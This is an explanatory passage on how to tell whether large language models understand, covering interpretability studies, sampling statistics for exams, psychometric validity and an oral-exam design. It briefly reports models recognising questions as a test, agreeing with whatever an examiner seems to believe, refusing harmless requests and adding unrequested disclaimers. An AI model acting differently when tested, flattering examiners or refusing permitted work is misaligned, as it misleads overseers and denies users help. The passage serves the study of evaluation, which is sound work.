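Intermediate steps alone do not amount to understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding a model might have.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways a thing can appear. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it in any of several languages. Its strongest activations were all for this bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which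 shows that the feature affects what the model writes. But a tourist can recognise the bridge in any photograph without knowing what holds it up, so having a concept is only a first step towards understanding a subject.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, and may keep track of those facts as they change. The best evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. One move can flip discs all over the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to choose legal moves, even in the quarter of possible games that start with an opening they had left out of its training.

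Li's team then used probes to look for the board inside the model. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, but more complicated ones worked. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes could read nearly every square correctly when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead. When researchers altered a disc in this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the board, not just carrying information about it. But Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, and keeping track of the wider world is much harder.

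### A small network that discovered a principle

Principled understanding, the third kind, connects many facts through a rule from which they all follow. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with addition on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network could do only this kind of addition.

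There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, like a student who has only memorised a set of revision cards. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too, although nobody had given it the rule.

The researchers worked out its method from the weights. In simplified form, it does the following for 55 + 71:

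1. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 making a full circle. So 55 becomes about 175° and 71 about 226°.
2. It adds the angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total is about 401°, which points the same way as 41°.
3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what is left. The cosine is largest when nothing is left, and that happens when c is 13.

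The score for each possible answer to a + b is therefore

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

where k is 1 in the steps above. With k = 1, however, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, almost as much as the 1 for 13. The network avoids such near ties by using five circles at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding up the scores. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5, and 12 and 14 would each score about −2.

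The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the others. They also found that the new method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. Its results on new sums jumped only when training erased the memorised ones. Training did this because it penalised large weights, and without such a penalty the jump didn't happen.

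The correct answers to new sums already showed that the network had found a general method, and looking inside showed which one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that other networks learn a different method for the same sums. Researchers call the two methods "Clock" and "Pizza". A Clock network and a Pizza network could both get all 12,769 sums right, so a test on those sums would not tell them apart.

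Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding why something is so, because it replaced separate facts with the rule that connects them. But the network can't add on a 12-hour clock, because training fixed the number of hours at 113. A pupil with the same limit would understand a little about clock arithmetic, but not much. Beckmann and Queloz would call the network's understanding crystallised, meaning that training produced it and it no longer adapts. Fluid understanding would let a system adapt and work out new principles when it meets a new kind of problem.

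Larger models use similar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a line that circles as it rises, and add them with a version of the Clock method.

### Many mechanisms at once

A large model seldom uses only one method to reach an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several methods at work in almost every prompt they studied, such as the two that Haiku uses for 36 + 59. When Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "sport" makes the names of all sports more likely, and Jordan's name makes "basketball" in particular more likely.

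Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised passages to general principles. Even Othello-GPT uses rules of thumb alongside its internal board. Some of its neurons track how far the game has gone and favour moves common at that stage, and the model seems to rely less on its board in the last few moves.

A rule of thumb can also override a principle in a model's answers. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that checks whether an argument is valid from its form alone. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument when its statements were implausible (apples are vegetations, and vegetations are institutions) than when they were plausible (apples are edible fruits). Other mechanisms, which respond to plausibility, had outweighed the one that checks the form.

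In another experiment, researchers removed weights that mattered only for a few particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically. This suggests that a model can have both memorised material and more general methods, and that the two are partly separate.

### Unfamiliar understanding or a heap of shortcuts

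These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only count which words tend to follow which, but people can still interpret them in two ways.

On the more generous reading, models have understanding of an unfamiliar kind. They connect different descriptions of one thing, keep track of a game board as it changes and apply rules to new cases, as people with understanding do. People also use rules of thumb. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without working out why, but still understands why the light is there.

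On the stricter reading, a collection of mechanisms does not amount to understanding, even if some of them are good. People can notice that a habit is misleading them and override it, and they try to explain many facts with a few principles. Beckmann and Queloz think models lack this drive towards simplicity. They still accept that models can have forms of understanding, but don't think this justifies the trust people place in a mind with simpler, more unified principles. Some critics go further and describe what models have as a store of heuristics or program templates.

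The two readings differ mainly over whether understanding has to be unified. If grasping how facts depend on one another is enough, a model can show understanding on some questions and not on others. Haiku's route through Texas meets this standard to a small degree, because it gave the right capital when the state changed, but the direct link from Dallas to Austin doesn't meet it. So the generous reading is right about some answers, but it doesn't justify concluding that the model understands geography in general, let alone everything it explains.

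### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the tracing had worked, and call them a biased sample. Their method also doesn't explain the attention layers, which move information between words. An important step seemed to happen there when Haiku named the opposite of "small". So if researchers find only a shortcut, the model may still contain a principle they missed.

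Researchers who look inside a model can also find the wrong principle. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that formulas for the Clock method account for 81% of the variation in the output of an artificial example of the Pizza method. Because formulas for the wrong method can fit this well, researchers need further tests to distinguish the two.

Newer tools can describe activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to put activations into words and another to reconstruct the activations from those words. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not directly reward true descriptions, so these descriptions, like a model's own explanations, have to be tested. The researchers checked their case studies by other methods.

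Researchers also disagree about how far inspection can go. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now focuses more on research that should soon help with safety. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may learn less from its text about how it solves them. Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can already understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. If so, they may not need substitute features.

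Even a complete account of how Haiku answered the question about Dallas would not by itself settle whether it understands. The account could show that the route through Texas contributed, say, 70% of the push towards "Austin" and the shortcut 30%, but whether 70% is enough depends on what one means by understanding. Searle, who thinks that no program understands, would say that even 100% is not enough.

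### "Nobody inspects a student's brain"

Teachers pass students without looking inside their heads, which is a good reason not to *require* the inspection of a model. If a model kept answering varied and truly new questions correctly, that would be good evidence of understanding even if nobody had traced any of its internal features. Inspecting a student's brain might well reveal a jumble of habits and half-remembered phrases too, but a teacher wouldn't fail the student for that.

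When examiners suspect a shortcut, they check how students got their answers, for example by looking for hidden notes, though they don't examine students' brains. A model can store far more memorized material in its weights than a student can hide in notes, so there is more reason to check how it gets its answers, and researchers can do this by looking inside it.

What researchers find inside a model still has to agree with how the model behaves. They could label some features "Texas" only because they had seen which texts activated those features and which answers changed when the features were altered. If they found only shortcuts in a model that kept answering new questions correctly, they would have good reason to suspect that they had missed something. A model can also have a sound mechanism for judging arguments and still reject a valid argument about apples.

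## How should one examine a system whose process is unknown?

Most people who use a language model can't trace its features, so they have to judge it by its answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a way to do this for any system, human or machine. They hold that a concept means nothing beyond its observable consequences, so in their view answering well is understanding, not just a sign of it. Block would disagree, but he could still use their method to measure how well a system answers.

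The examiner first fixes a scope, which is a set of questions and a rule for drawing from it. A scope for arithmetic that suits a fifteen-year-old would not suit a professor. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the system understands the subject, within that scope, if it meets two conditions:

- Its average score over the whole scope reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7.
- It almost never gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0.

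A pharmacist who gets 95% of prescriptions right and recommends a lethal dose for the rest would meet the first condition but not the second. "I don't know" scores badly as a response to 1 + 1 but well as a response to a question whose answer nobody could know.

To decide how rare ridiculous answers must be, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest choosing how many questions the system should have a 95% chance of getting through without giving a ridiculous answer. If that number is 100, the system can give a ridiculous answer to only about one question in 2,000.

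### 299 questions without a failure

Nobody can ask every question in an interesting scope, but an examiner can draw questions at random. Suppose a system fails 1% of the questions in the scope. It has a 0.99 chance of passing one random question and a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n of them. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, a system that fails 1% or more would get through 299 questions less than 5% of the time. An examiner who sees 299 passes and no failures can therefore have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. (This is not the same as a 95% probability, which would also depend on how reliable the system seemed beforehand.)

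After n questions without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n:

| Random questions, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

An examiner who allows one failure needs 473 questions to reach the 1% limit. Showing that ridiculous answers are as rare as one in 2,000 takes nearly 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions as a rule of thumb for the average score and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. If a person marks each answer for $10, the 10,000-question test costs $100,000.

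The calculation assumes nothing about what happens inside the system, so it is useful when the process is unknown. But it covers only questions drawn from the scope. If the scope is a textbook's exercises, a system that has memorised the textbook will pass. The result also depends on the mix of questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the multiple-choice test MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If these were the whole scope, a system could get 20 of the chemistry questions wrong, about one in 15, and still fail less than 1% of the total.

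The system must also behave the same way outside the examination. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised their questions as a test.

### "An explanation is worth a thousand questions"

Teachers ask far fewer than 299 questions, and ask for reasons instead. Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain mathematically why this can work. They define an explanation as an unambiguous procedure, such as a program, an equation or a table, that also answers many questions nobody has asked. If a system produces a correct procedure for long multiplication, the examiner may not need to ask for 37 × 48 and 52 × 19 separately.

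In their example, half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half about literature. Once the examiner has the multiplication procedure from an explanation, only the literature half is uncertain, so the margin of error for the whole scope is half as wide. Without the explanation, the examiner would need about four times as many questions to get the same margin for the average score, and twice as many for ridiculous answers. If explanations cover a share p of the scope, they reduce the number of questions needed by a factor of between 1 ÷ (1 − p) and 1 ÷ (1 − p)². With 90% covered, that factor is between 10 and 100.

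Leyton-Brown and Shoham say this assumes that the system really used the procedure it gave and, even more optimistically, that it would apply the procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. The student argument needs something like the second assumption, though people who make the argument seldom mention it.

If the system follows its multiplication procedure 98% of the time, its multiplication errors make up 1% of the whole scope, which is already too many for a 1% limit. An examiner who stopped asking about multiplication after hearing the explanation would never discover these errors. Checking multiplication separately to the 1% standard would take 299 questions, so the explanation would not have saved the examiner any questions.

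The assumption is safe if the explanation is a program that a computer runs, because the program then produces the answers. The potemkin experiment showed that the assumption is not safe for an explanation in words. In Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, explanations helped on average, but for some combinations of model and dataset they gave no detectable help or made prediction worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test in which both people and language models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues call its results positive. So a model's explanation is a reason to expect certain answers, but the examiner still has to ask some of the questions it covers.

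### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

An examiner could choose questions using the five levels of tasks about algorithms in *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024). One of the algorithms is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. For 948 and 462, the remainders are 24, 6 and 0, so the GCD is 6, the last remainder before 0.

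| Level | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve a simple case | Find the GCD of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show every step | Find the GCD of 462 and 948 |
| 3 | State the general method | Write a program for it |
| 4 | Find a case with a given property, or explain the method to a particular listener | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 (it is 34) |
| 5 | Reason about a change | Does doubling the larger number always add steps? (No: 3 and 2 take two divisions, but 6 and 2 take one) |

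A fixed script could pass the first three levels. Reid and Vempala tried the scale on 23 students who said they understood the algorithm they were asked about. Scores fell with each level, and doctoral students did significantly better than undergraduates only at levels 4 and 5.

The language models were nearly perfect at writing the program but worse at working through an example, while the students were better at the example. A teacher who has seen a student write the program might reasonably skip the simple sums, but someone examining a model can't. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models may not have this weakness.

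A question's level also doesn't show whether the model has seen it before. One level 5 question is why neighbouring Fibonacci numbers make Euclid's method slow, which many textbooks explain. Reid and Vempala partly addressed this problem by using random numbers in their calculation questions, so the exact sums were almost certainly new.

### Tests made for people

If models find different things difficult than people do, a human test may not measure the same thing in a model. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of 0 would not mean that it had died. In their 2025 paper, revised in 2026, they argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI.

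Their argument comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as open-mindedness directly, so they assume that each answer on a personality test depends partly on the trait:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the answer as a number, ξ is the strength of the trait, α is a constant and ε is random noise. The loading λ measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Psychologists estimate α and λ from a sample of people. They can use the test to compare two groups only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to.

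For one test item, people rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. Because the scores are standardised, squaring the loading gives the share of variation in the answers that the trait accounts for, here 36%. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the test 100 times and got a loading of 0.25, or about 6%. So an answer to this item is much weaker evidence of open-mindedness in GPT-4 than in a person, if GPT-4 has such a trait at all. The comparison is rough, because it treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people.

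Freiesleben (2026) gives the best reply in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. People who hear that a model can reason expect of it what they would expect of a person who can reason. Starting from the human concept helps keep the word's meaning in line with those expectations, whereas using "reasoning" for a new trait would mislead people. Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to write down how an ability should relate to others before they build a test for it. In people, for instance, reasoning correlates with working memory but is largely independent of emotional intelligence. If models' scores don't show these relations, he would usually suspect the test first, but he accepts that the human theory may need changing. He also concedes that a test's validity depends partly on who takes it, since the questions may have been in a model's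 training data.

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *Position*, also want to keep the methods of human testing, but they would re-estimate each question's difficulty from AI systems' answers. Models have done well on questions that people find hard, but have wrongly answered whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger.

Concepts from human psychology can help predict what models will do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales, several of them for abilities such as logical reasoning. If a question demands level 4 of an ability and a model has only level 2, the model will probably fail. Using these ratings, the researchers predicted 15 models' answers to new kinds of task more accurately than they could using methods that did not include the ratings.

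Designing a test specifically for AI does not make it valid. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, and the answers were consistent enough to reveal five traits. But when 151 people rated the models' behavior, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions.

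Contreras also had language models rate the same behaviour. On responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models, this is only suggestive, but it gives an examiner who uses a language model to mark answers a reason to compare some of the marks with a person's.

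Sühr and colleagues' objection is more serious for personality tests than for examinations in a subject. Whether Sydney is colder in July is a fact about the Earth, and the right answer doesn't depend on who took the test before. But whether one can infer from a few right answers that the rest would be right too does depend on the test-takers. An examiner can therefore give a model questions written for students, provided they are new to it, but needs separate evidence to justify that inference.

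Sühr and colleagues also adopt the psychologist Paul Meehl's demand that a test should put a theory in "grave danger". For an oral examination, this means choosing questions that a model would probably fail if it did not understand.

### An oral examination on one concept

Suppose the concept is regression to the mean. When someone picks out extreme results that were partly due to luck, the next results tend to be closer to the average.

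The examiner begins by asking for a definition. A good one shows little more than that the model has met the concept before.

Next, the examiner makes up a case without naming the concept. A bakery chain has 100 branches, which each burn an average of 40 loaves a month. In March the ten worst branches averaged 60, so the chain gave them new oven thermometers, and in April they averaged 50. In this chain, about half of a branch's distance from the average usually carries over to the next month. The examiner asks whether the thermometers helped. The ten branches were 20 loaves above average, and half of 20 is 10, so they would have fallen to about 50 anyway. The figures are therefore no evidence that the thermometers helped. If the model works this out, it is less likely to be reciting a stock example. Naming the concept would have made the test easier by telling the model what to recall.

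Now the examiner changes one condition, so that the chain chose the ten branches by lot. Their average fell from 40 to 30. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this fall, because these branches were not above average at the start. The thermometers may have helped, though a good answer would also mention the need to compare these branches with the other 90. The examiner uses this version to catch a model that has learned to mention regression to the mean whenever a story compares before and after. Such a model might pass the first version but would fail this one.

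Researchers have used the same idea in arithmetic. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to add numbers such as 27 and 62 in base 9. The second column in base 9 counts nines instead of tens, so the answer is 100. GPT-4 did better than chance, but much worse than on ordinary addition.

In the fourth step, the examiner argues that because the worst branches went from 60 burnt loaves to 50 and the ten best went from 20 to 30, the branches are becoming more alike and will soon all burn about 40. Someone who knows the definition could easily accept this. The mistake is to follow only the branches that were extreme in March. Other branches have bad luck in April and take their places, so the spread across all 100 can stay the same. If the model finds the mistake, it is less likely to have passed by agreeing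 with whatever the examiner seemed to believe, a habit that training on people's preferences might encourage.

A model may also have learned that people who ask for a flaw expect one. When Reid and Vempala asked about a true statement on greatest common divisors, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often kept offering counterexamples even after finding that the earlier ones failed. The examiner should therefore include some sound arguments and ask *whether* they contain a mistake.

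Finally, the examiner repeats the examination in a new conversation, with another story, other numbers and different wording. Within one conversation, the model reads its own earlier answers and the examiner's reactions before each reply, and may pick up hints from them. A new conversation removes those hints, and a second success makes luck a less likely explanation. New wording also matters. Ananya reports that older models changed as many as 58% of their decisions about what a sentence implied when researchers reworded it without changing its meaning.

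Repeating the question in a second conversation does little to rule out a shortcut stored in the model's weights, because both conversations use the same weights. Similarly, Contreras counted 30 runs of one model as a single subject because the runs are not independent.

### How much each question adds

In the invented example, a good explanation raised the examiner's confidence that a model understands a topic from 0.5 to 0.6. The model understood 90 of the 150 topics it explained well. Suppose the examiner now asks the model to apply each explanation to a fresh case, and that it passes with probability 0.9 if it understands the topic and 0.2 if it doesn't. It will pass on 81 of the 90 topics it understands and 12 of the 60 it doesn't. A pass raises the examiner's confidence to 81 ÷ 93, or about 0.87.

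The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, compared with 1.5 for the explanation. A failure would have lowered the examiner's confidence to about 0.16, so this question is a real test of the claim of understanding.

How much a second question helps depends on what the 12 topics that the model passed without understanding have in common. If the model again passes 90% of the time on topics it understands, about 73 of those 81 will remain.

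| Second question | Topics passed with understanding | Topics passed without | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 73 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Open to the same shortcut | 73 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Aimed at that shortcut | 73 | 1 | 0.99 |

In the first row, a model that doesn't understand has the usual 0.2 chance of passing the second question, regardless of how it did on the first. In the second row, the chance is 0.7, because the shortcut that got the model through the first question usually works again. A second bakery story in which the chain picks the worst branches is a question of this kind. If the shortcut always worked again, the second pass would add no evidence that the model understands.

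Questions in existing tests seem to overlap a great deal. Zhuang and colleagues report that about 3% of the questions in six well-known tests were enough to reconstruct models' scores on all six. Such overlap matters when the examiner wants to know whether understanding or a shortcut produced the answers. It does not affect the calculation with 299 questions, which requires random draws but doesn't depend on why the system passed.

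A second question can also be more informative than an independent one, as the last row shows. If most of the 12 passes came from mentioning regression to the mean in every before-and-after story, the question about branches chosen by lot would expose nearly all of them. To write such a question, the examiner has to guess which shortcut the model might be using, and a wrong guess can lead to the result in the second row.
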